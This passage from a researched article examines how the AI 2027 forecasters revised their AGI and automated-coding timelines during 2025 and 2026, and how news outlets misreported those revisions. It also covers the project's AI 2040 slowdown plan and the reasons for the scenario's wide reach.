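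In a November post on X, Kokotajlo agreed that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario was published and were now "a bit longer still". His own estimate had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland moved his estimate to 2035 the same month because of early results from a new model.

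On 22 November, the team added a paragraph to the scenario's opening page "to prevent misunderstandings". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Previously, visitors had to open a footnote to learn this. The new paragraph still didn't give the medians.

The new model followed on 31 December, and the two forecasters updated their AGI medians again in January.

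| Date | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | News coverage at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Launch coverage, mostly without the medians |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | None known |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | None known |
| November 2025 | "Around 2030" | 2035 | Trade press |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The Guardian and others |

In the November trade coverage, the Marketing AI Institute reported that the authors' "new consensus" was around 2030. That was Kokotajlo's view, but Lifland's median was around 2035. The institute also reported Marcus's complaint that the US had built national policy around the 2027 date, which he had always rejected. Vance's remark, the best-known sign of official interest in the scenario, falls far short of supporting that claim.

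The January update made headlines but hardly changed either forecaster's AGI date. If a bare year is read as the middle of that year, as the authors read it, Kokotajlo's median moved about five months later between November and January, and Lifland's moved six months earlier. The five-month shift doesn't mean much, because "around 2030" is a vague date. Nearly all of the lengthening had happened by November, when almost nobody outside the field was reporting it.

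### What the new model changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the timelines and takeoff models that accompanied the scenario. It simulates AI taking over coding and then "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running), as well as the growth in ability that follows.

The project compared the old and new models by setting every input to Lifland's median. The old one gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if the length of tasks AI can complete grew at an accelerating rate, and September 2028 if it grew steadily. The new one gave December 2031. The project focused on the larger gap, of about five years, because the new model also assumes accelerating growth, and it broke the gap down roughly as follows:

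- Two years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had overlooked the fact that improvements to AI software get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much the intermediate systems would speed up research.
- One year came from lower forecasts of the leading company's computing power and staff.
- One year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, where the old model had counted only labour.
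- One year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly to do with how fast task lengths grow.

Only the last of these reflects AI's actual progress. The project attributed 0.6 of a year, or about seven months, to AI having improved more slowly than expected on METR's tasks at 80% reliability. Even that figure leaves out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had done well on the 50% version of the measure. So most of the five years came from changes to how the project modelled the future. The longer forecasts were therefore weak evidence that AI was falling behind, and better evidence that titotal and the other critics had been right to distrust the old model. However, the new model kept the accelerating growth that they had disliked most. Kokotajlo found that replacing it with steady growth, while keeping his other inputs, pushed his forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to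 2034.

Neither forecaster adopted the model's dates unchanged. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but his own was mid-2032, because he expected the model to contain mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. He gave a 10% chance to a date before mid-2027 and another 10% to a date after 2085. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had.

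Kokotajlo kept the median the model gave with his inputs but widened his forecast in both directions. He put a 9% chance on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on there still being no AGI in 2050. His instinct was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he thought this was probably wrong and mostly relied on the model's result, which is why his forecast had lengthened.

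He still expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps a year or two later and with no company as far ahead of its rivals as OpenBrain is in the scenario. He also wrote that he had private information pointing towards shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited it in roughly one to three months.

### Five articles

The Guardian was probably the first national newspaper to cover the update. Its article, *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026), came out on 6 January, six days after the model, and the Irish Examiner reprinted it as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* covered the same update, as did Sheridan's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) in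 the business magazine Inc. The AI Futures Project also objected to articles in the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The table's comparisons for those two articles rely on the project's description.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Headline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 6 January | "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" | Autonomous coding moves from 2027 to the early 2030s; superintelligence is now 2034 |
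| The Independent | By 27 January | "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'" | Autonomous coding moves from 2027 to the 2030s; superintelligence moves from late 2027 to 2034 |
| Inc. | By 19 January | "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline" | The end of humanity in April 2027 gives way to superintelligence in 2034 |
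| Washington Post | By 27 January | "The world has a few more years" | The old most likely year against a run of the new model, and against Kokotajlo's new medians |
| Daily Mirror | By 27 January | "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity" | The old most likely year against a run of the new model |

Several of the headlines were more misleading than the articles under them. The Guardian's was about a delay to the destruction of humanity, but the article reported that the new forecast "does not contain a guess" for when that might happen. The model is about how capable AI becomes and when, and was never meant to date an extinction. The warning in the Independent's headline came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, though a reader of the headline would assume it came from one of the forecasters. Barez told the paper that he disagreed with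 the project's timeline.

Both papers also quoted Kokotajlo's remark about things going somewhat slower. The Independent introduced it as his explanation of the December update, but he had written it in a November post. The Guardian left out the end of that post, where he gave his date as around 2030, so its readers saw only the later dates.

The Guardian also quoted other experts, which made the revision look like part of a wider loss of confidence. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had been pushing their timelines out over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were. But one commenter under the AI Futures Project's later correction thought his own median AGI timeline had shortened by about a year during 2025.

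Inc. made the most serious mistakes. Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humanity dies out in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030. Sheridan was probably working from the Guardian's article, because hers repeats quotations from Murray, Marcus and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that also appear there. The Guardian's article mentions that Kokotajlo released AI 2027 "in April", and she may have combined that month with the year in the title. She also wrote that Vance had urged Pope Leo to help avoid the outcomes in the document. In his interview with Douthat, Vance had hoped that the pope would give moral leadership on AI, but he didn't connect this to the scenario.

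Smaller outlets repeated the story within a day. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), from 7 January, called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer", though it noted that 2027 had not been a certainty. TechCentral.ie put the possible extinction in "the mid-2030s", the same mistake the BBC had made in August. The Guardian had given the correct date, mid-2030, which is easy to misread as "mid-2030s".

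### Were the authors' complaints fair?

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a correction on 27 January. The AI Futures Project said the articles contained three errors and named the outlets responsible for each.

They accused the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident of some milestone in 2027. The accusation is plainly true of Inc., and the word "exactly" in the Mirror's headline makes it believable there too. It is harsh on the Guardian, which said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess for autonomous coding and that some of the team had longer timelines. That describes the coding milestone quite accurately, since Kokotajlo had given it even odds by the end of 2027 and the others' medians were later. The Guardian's fault was its emphasis, because the article opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his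 timeline for AI doom" and gave the qualification several paragraphs later.

The second complaint was that every outlet except Inc. had compared two different kinds of date. The old date, 2027, was the authors' most likely year, while the new ones came from a median-parameter run of the new model. The authors' medians had always been later than 2027, so part of the apparent delay was a gap that already existed in April 2025. The Guardian and the Independent both compared the two kinds of date, although the Independent correctly explained that 2027 had been "the most likely year".

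Both papers also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". That should have warned them that 2027 was the wrong starting point, and an attentive reader could have worked it out from the quote.

The third complaint was that the same four outlets had presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The model's website lets visitors change the inputs and see how the forecast dates change. When the articles came out, the site opened with Lifland's median inputs, and the authors say the explanation at the top left made this clear. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did, so attributing his settings to Kokotajlo made Kokotajlo look much less worried than he was.

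The authors seem to have accused the wrong outlets of this error. Inc. is not on their list, but it made the error explicitly when it wrote, "Now, Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034". The Guardian attributed the date to "the new forecast" by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, which is defensible on its own but misleading under a headline about one expert, and it never mentioned Lifland. The Independent did better than either. It attributed 2034 to the group's model and separately reported that Kokotajlo's own prediction was around 2030, but it did not explain that his prediction was for AGI, not superintelligence.

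### How far the forecasts moved

A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic on both dates. The table shows four such comparisons, followed by the comparison most readers would have taken from the news.

| What is compared | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's AGI median | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
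| Superhuman coder, Lifland's median inputs, steady growth in the old model | September 2028 | December 2031 | 3.25 years |
| Superhuman coder, Lifland's median inputs, accelerating growth in the old model | January 2027 | December 2031 | About 5 years |
| The date in the title against the date in the news | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The 2034 date was for superintelligence, which the authors expect some time after AGI, so the AGI medians alone don't show how far that forecast moved. In the December post, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, and he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, which suggests a median for superintelligence of roughly 2035 or 2036. His April 2025 median for superintelligence cannot have been earlier than mid-2031, his median for AGI at the time, because a superintelligence is by definition at least as capable as an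 AGI. His forecast for superintelligence therefore moved by about five years at most.

The same reasoning gives a smaller limit for Kokotajlo. His inputs gave a date of about 2029 for the Automated Coder, and he wrote that his thoughts on takeoff were "pretty similar" to Lifland's, so his median for superintelligence was probably 2032 or a little earlier. In April 2025 it was no earlier than mid-2028, so it moved by at most about four years. Both limits are approximate because medians do not add up exactly, but neither is close to seven years.

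The seven-year figure can be defended only as a change in the model's output. With accelerating growth, the old model's median-parameter run reached a superhuman coder in January 2027. The scenario allows nine months from there to superintelligence, which puts it in late 2027, while the new model's run gave 2034. An article could therefore have accurately reported that the forecast from one version of the model had moved later by between six and seven years, but none of the three articles by the Guardian, the Independent and Inc. presented the change that way. Lifland had never believed the old model's early dates, however, and the forecast from the version with steady growth moved by only about five years.

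The Independent did print a better figure, "about a three-year delay", which matches the original wording of the December post, preserved in an audio version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). On 8 January the project fixed an error in its comparison of the two models, which moved the new model's dates slightly later, and the post now gives 3.25 to 5 years. The three years referred to the automation of coding, but the Independent put the figure in the same sentence as the 2034 date for superintelligence. The article had earlier placed superintelligence in 2027, so readers could not tell why a three-year delay had moved the date by seven years.

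### The reporters' side

The authors accepted part of the blame. In their correction, they wrote that comparing the old most likely year with the new model run was wrong "but tricky", because they "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They added that people other than these journalists had also had trouble following the changes.

Reporters could easily take 2027 as the original forecast. AI 2027 had the year in its title, its website showed one set of dates as soon as it loaded, and Kokotajlo had told the New York Times "we predict" on launch day. The old medians for AGI were mostly in blog posts and on social media. Astral Codex Ten had explained Kokotajlo's move to 2028 at launch, but few reporters would think to check a nine-month-old blog post for the starting point of a new forecast. The new figures were also complicated. The December post gave three dates from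 Lifland alone for when AI would automate coding: late 2030, the model's median for the Automated Coder; mid-2032, Lifland's own median for it; and December 2031, from a median-parameter run for the slightly harder superhuman coder.

Even Lifland, one of the forecasters, doesn't always insist on the distinction, so it is understandable if a general reporter misses it. Discussing the scenario's dates on AXRP in August 2026, he said "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

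Confusion about medians doesn't excuse all of the misreporting. The paragraph about the most likely year had been on the scenario's opening page for more than six weeks when the Guardian's article came out. Nor does that confusion explain the claim that the scenario predicted the world would end in April 2027, which anyone could have checked by scrolling through it.

### No corrections

In a comment under the correction, a reader with experience of a similar case asked whether the authors had contacted the press. One of them, from the AI Futures Project, replied that they had written to each publication's contact address and that only one had answered. The author did not name that publication but said it "denied that there was anything wrong in their article". The reader advised writing directly to the journalists and their editors. It is not known whether the authors did so.

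None of the five outlets is known to have corrected its article. The online versions at The Independent and the Irish Examiner carry no correction, and the Irish Examiner's still gives 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The authors switched the model's website to open with Kokotajlo's inputs, so that a reporter who looked up his forecast would find it.

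## February to December 2026: shorter timelines, and who reported them

When Kokotajlo published his longer forecast at the end of 2025, he wrote that he expected to shorten it within about three months. He did so on 2 April 2026, and again in August and November. By August he and Lifland had both returned to roughly the dates for automated coding they gave when AI 2027 came out, and in November they moved them earlier still. The press seems to have paid less attention to these changes than to the longer forecasts of January, though the evidence is thin.

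### Grading the scenario

By February 2026, the authors could check the scenario's predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each numerical prediction by how fast the real world had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means equally fast and 0.5 means half as fast. They put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and thought most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule.

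The individual results varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

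The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories first gives 58–66%, the
source of the 65% figure. Averaging them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this a worse guide. The figure also depends on which prediction is used for comparison. On METR's measure of coding tasks, AI was moving at 104% of the speed of a typical run of the 2025 timelines model that matched the scenario's pace, but at only 66% of the speed of the graph the authors had posted on Twitter, which Lifland later admitted nobody had checked. Anyone who remembered that graph had good reason to think AI was well behind schedule.

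In the scenario, the rapid climb to superintelligence begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, so the climb would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%, and by August their range was 70–90%.

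That spring, a newsletter writer cited the February grading in an essay about where AI was heading, but got a detail wrong. The essay said that AI's speed-up of its own development was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. Two of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the low score came mostly from a change of starting point. They now thought AI had been less useful to researchers in early 2025 than they had assumed, so the whole curve was lower, but it was rising at about the expected rate. The writer thanked them and added two corrections, though no newspaper had done as much in January.

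### April and August

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their medians for TED-AI, their term for AGI, also moved about a year and a half earlier. Counting back from the January figures puts Kokotajlo's at about mid-2029 and Lifland's at about mid-2033.

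Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected. METR had revised its measurements, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters had previously thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

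Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, at 80% reliability, and he cut this to one year. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. The one-year figure is his judgement about what the milestone requires, and no measurement could have confirmed it.

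Besides test results, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had reached an annualised $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected research to be automated even sooner.

The August update changed the method more than the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that forecasting from METR's task lengths had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is accelerating. titotal had made a similar argument a year earlier. The team therefore added two other forecasting methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the companies' programmers.

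The uplift method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it lets the doublings speed up.

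The starting point is the weak part of the estimate. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other guesses unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029, and starting from 4 gives about September 2027.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he became somewhat more confident. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views, although they had mostly tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

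Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Brendan Halstead, giving his own forecast for the first time, said January 2029. In April 2025 Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and Lifland's median for it had been 2030. The Automated Coder is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so their timelines were still slightly longer than in April 2025, but most of the delay that newspapers had reported in January was gone.

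Until August, the team had not decided whether to forecast what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and some of the forecasters had assumed the latter. In August it specified that all its dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates than the team gives.

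### "In 2027 after all"

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest forecast change of the year. All six authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

The new forecast was for a different milestone from the April and August forecasts, so the dates in the table's last row are not directly comparable with the others.

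| Date in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automated Coder (median) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April | Automated Coder (median) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August | Automated Coder (median) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

An Automated Coder only has to take over the programming, whereas a SAR has to be good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Kokotajlo's forecast for the SAR had moved by a year or more, even though his rows for August and November look similar. He had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland moved further. A company with a SAR would hardly need human programmers, so his date for the Automated Coder can't be later than his date for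 the SAR. This means his Automated Coder date must have moved by about two years in less than three months.

The 35–65% for TED-AI seems to be the range of the authors' individual estimates. If so, at least one of them still thought TED-AI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. The claim that "the authors predict AGI in 2027" would therefore be wrong for part of the team, much as it was in April 2025.

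The team's own title, which ended "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", didn't help, because "after all" suggests that they had once predicted 2027, given up on it, and been right the first time. That is close to the story they had complained about in January.

### The evidence for the change

The biggest influence was a METR report on Anthropic, published a few days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself.

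Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Dividing the doubling multiplicatively gives 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) This is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, and faster staff still have to wait for their experiments. Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

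The authors estimated that AI's contribution to its own development was now five months ahead of the scenario. In August it had been well behind, much further than most other measures of pace. Some of that change may be a real jump in what AI can do. But nobody can observe this quantity directly, and an estimate that goes from far behind to well ahead in three months is probably not very precise. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation would give an effect of only about 1.2.

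The authors then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point AI gains on a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
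| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| The team's own model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method keeps only the model runs that match the new evidence and checks when they reach a SAR. If the runs must also show AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because most runs that reach 1.7 take less than six months to get there from 1.2.

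Most of the methods that point to 2027 rely on evidence about a single company, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds. The model's date also comes from a small minority of its runs, to which it had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. They said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main result.

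### Arguments about the new forecast

Mowshowitz (2026) covered the update eight days later in his newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*. He agreed with the direction but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He was also puzzled that they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace, and thought they should have changed their minds months earlier.

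The most detailed objection came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts with the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People who expect AGI to take a long time often accept that AI could automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because it would still need data from other fields. METR studied AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds. This is a strong point against the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI, but it doesn't affect the forecast for the SAR.

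Tadepalli next questioned how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a large part of the explanation, but it had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thought it would be "crazy" for a company whose researchers had become much more productive not to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in that computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

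He also distrusted the staff's reports. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic researchers had used emoji to show how much the latest model sped them up, and the figure reached 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI models. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best models, which by the same method implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

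The OpenAI comparison is weaker than it looks because the company asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli's two explanations also don't fully explain METR's central estimate of 2. If they simply multiply, 1.24 times 1.12 is about 1.4. But that is within METR's range, and he expected AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies, so he could be right if Anthropic's real acceleration was near the bottom of the range.

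Tadepalli's evidence from outside Anthropic was that Google DeepMind had caught up. Its new Gemini models were doing very well on benchmarks, although its reported research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like what METR described at Anthropic. If a lab can catch up without a large boost from AI, the boost may not yet matter that much. He admitted that DeepMind might still be behind in unreleased models.

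Ege Erdil, a researcher with longer timelines than Kokotajlo, debated him on Patel's podcast at the end of November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that society needed a plan either way. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) said he had expected a fiercer debate.

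### Who reported the shorter timelines

The known coverage is sparse, and most of it appeared in newsletters and podcasts.

| Revision in 2026 | Known news coverage | Known newsletters, blogs and podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February: 65% of the scenario's pace | – | One newsletter, later corrected |
| 2 April: about a year and a half earlier | – | – |
| 16 August: slightly earlier | – | – |
| 10 November: SAR likely in 2027 | Defense One, on experts in general | Mowshowitz, Tadepalli, Patel |

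General web searches for news of the November update found only one article from a news organisation. Defense One, a US publication about the military, ran it on 19 November, and it also appeared on the government technology site Nextgov/FCW. The full headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) adds that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" is fair for a chance of 35–65%, but the forecast was for TED-AI, and superintelligence is a higher bar. The headline does not name the AI Futures Project, so the article is better evidence that a change in expert opinion made the news than that this forecast did.

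The searches did not go through the archives of the Guardian, the Independent, Inc., the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror by name, and did not cover the April update. It is therefore unknown whether any of these five outlets, which the authors criticised in January, told their readers about the reversal. A dash in the table means that no coverage was found, though some may exist.

The comparison with January is also unfair because the authors named those five outlets in their correction, which made the articles easy to find. Nobody seems to have drawn up a similar list for April or November, so some of the difference may be in how easy the articles are to find rather than in how many were published. A fair test would be to search each paper's archive for "Kokotajlo" from April to December.

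The newsletters mostly reported the uncertainty but were less precise about the milestones. Mowshowitz distinguished six things that people might mean by a timeline, from the arrival of a particular ability to everyone's death, yet he described both SAR and TED-AI as forms of superintelligence. The next day, in his weekly round-up *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers that superintelligent AI researchers, or even AI capable of all remote work, might arrive within a year, and added, "We also might not."

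Tadepalli reported the 35–65% accurately, but in the next sentence he wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027," which overstates a chance that may be as low as 35%. When Patel introduced the debate with Erdil, he gave Kokotajlo's estimate as more than 50% before 2029, but a few lines later wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". This may well be Kokotajlo's view, but it is a much stronger statement than the estimate.

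On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate their own research "any year now", and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He had given 80,000 Hours the same median in July. These odds were much harder to misreport than "we predict" in the New York Times eighteen months earlier.

### A 2034 headline in October

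Less than two weeks after the testimony, the website Auton AI News published "Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034" (Voss, 2026). Voss wrote that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034.

The correct dates were 2028 and December 2030. The article repeated the mistakes of the January coverage and made one worse. Its headline gave 2034, the model's date for superintelligence, as the date for AGI, though the article itself later used that date for superintelligence.

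More importantly, the forecast was nine months old. Voss did not mention the April or August updates, in which Kokotajlo had brought forward his date for automated coding by about two years. The article was otherwise up to date, and discussed GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores from September 2026. Voss also cited the supposed delay, along with sceptics such as Marcus, as evidence that researchers in general were losing faith in rapid progress. By October, Kokotajlo's forecasts supported the opposite conclusion.

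On 9 September, the opening page of AI 2027 still linked to the January forecasts as "our latest forecasts". Kokotajlo and colleagues had not updated the link after their April or August forecasts, so a reporter who followed it would have found later dates than they now expected. But Kokotajlo did not expect AGI in 2034 even in the January forecasts, and the newer ones were on the project's blog.

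One article on a small website shows that the old story was still being told, but it isn't evidence that many people still believed it. No audience figure is available for the article.

### AI 2040, a plan with a date in its title

In July 2026, between the April and August updates, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It was the project's response to some readers of AI 2027 who had asked for a good ending based on actions the authors would actually recommend. Reporters could again mistake the year in the title for a forecast.

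In the story, the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after more than a decade of slower work. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduced a long interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised the plan's four principles.

- **Buy time.** AI research continues, but at something like its ordinary pace.
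- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what values they give them. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should reveal "everything but the model weights".
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the most capable systems.
- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the datacentres built since it began. Otherwise they would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and it would go even faster than before.

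The plan depends on verification. Kokotajlo argued that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacentres that countries could declare and inspect. He put the initial cost of the equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, and thought it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacentre. He said a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

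Life would still change extremely fast during the slowdown. The scenario pauses at TED-AI in the mid-2030s, while the economy roughly doubles each year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend paid to every citizen.

The authors thought there was a 5–20% chance that governments would adopt the plan or something like it, and Kokotajlo thought there was about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they did. He published it anyway because he thought it was good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

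The team gave the launch to Axios first. Axios' *First look* correctly described 2040 as the date to which the authors wanted to delay superintelligence. But it did not say when they expected superintelligence if nobody slowed it down, so readers could not tell how long a delay they were asking for. Rodriguez and Cox were clearer, writing that Plan A was "not a prediction of what will happen" and giving Kokotajlo's median of the end of 2028 for full automation of AI research.

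Neither account confused the plan with a forecast, and no other writer is known to have done so. But two accounts are too few to show that nobody did, particularly as both came from interviewers who had spoken to Kokotajlo. The number of people who read AI 2040 is also unknown. The "millions" in the 80,000 Hours introduction refers to readers of AI 2027.

The year does belong to a real forecast, but not one of the authors'. Patel gave 2040 as Erdil's median for full automation.

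## What drove the reach

AI 2027 has a much larger known audience than anything else by its authors. The best-supported explanation is that YouTube recommended videos about a story that many people wanted to watch. It is much less clear why the April 2025 launch succeeded, because nobody has published figures on how the website's first million visitors found it, and the evidence is mostly the opinions of people who took part in the launch.

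The table ranks the proposed causes by the strength of the evidence for them. A cause near the bottom may still have mattered a great deal, and the order of rows 4 to 8 is debatable.

| Rank | Proposed cause | Who proposes it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YouTube's recommendations | Messinger | Only about 4% of the main video's traffic came from outside YouTube |
| 2 | The story | Lifland, Messinger | Several video-makers did unusually well with it |
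| 3 | Production, presenter and tested titles | Messinger | The same team's second video also did very well |
| 4 | Podcast hosts and newspapers | Alexander, Chen | Early view counts |
| 5 | Alexander's prose and readers | Lifland, Alexander | The authors' own judgement |
| 6 | The website | Habryka | The designers' judgement, and requests for similar sites |
| 7 | The authors' credentials and record | Neel Nanda, a donor | Headlines that mention them |
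| 8 | The year in the title | Online commenters | Opinions only |
| 9 | Vance's mention | Nobody in particular | None |

### How people found the video

The 80,000 Hours video is the best-documented case, because Messinger published its statistics and her explanation of its success. She credited the story, the cinematic look, Floyd's charm as a presenter, a strong opening, an emotional ending and the use of serious researchers as "credibility signals". The look was partly luck, because the team had aimed for something more like a Vox explainer, but its producer and editor, Phoebe Brooks, came from the film world. After the release, the team kept trying new titles and thumbnails with YouTube's testing tool, which Messinger called crucial.

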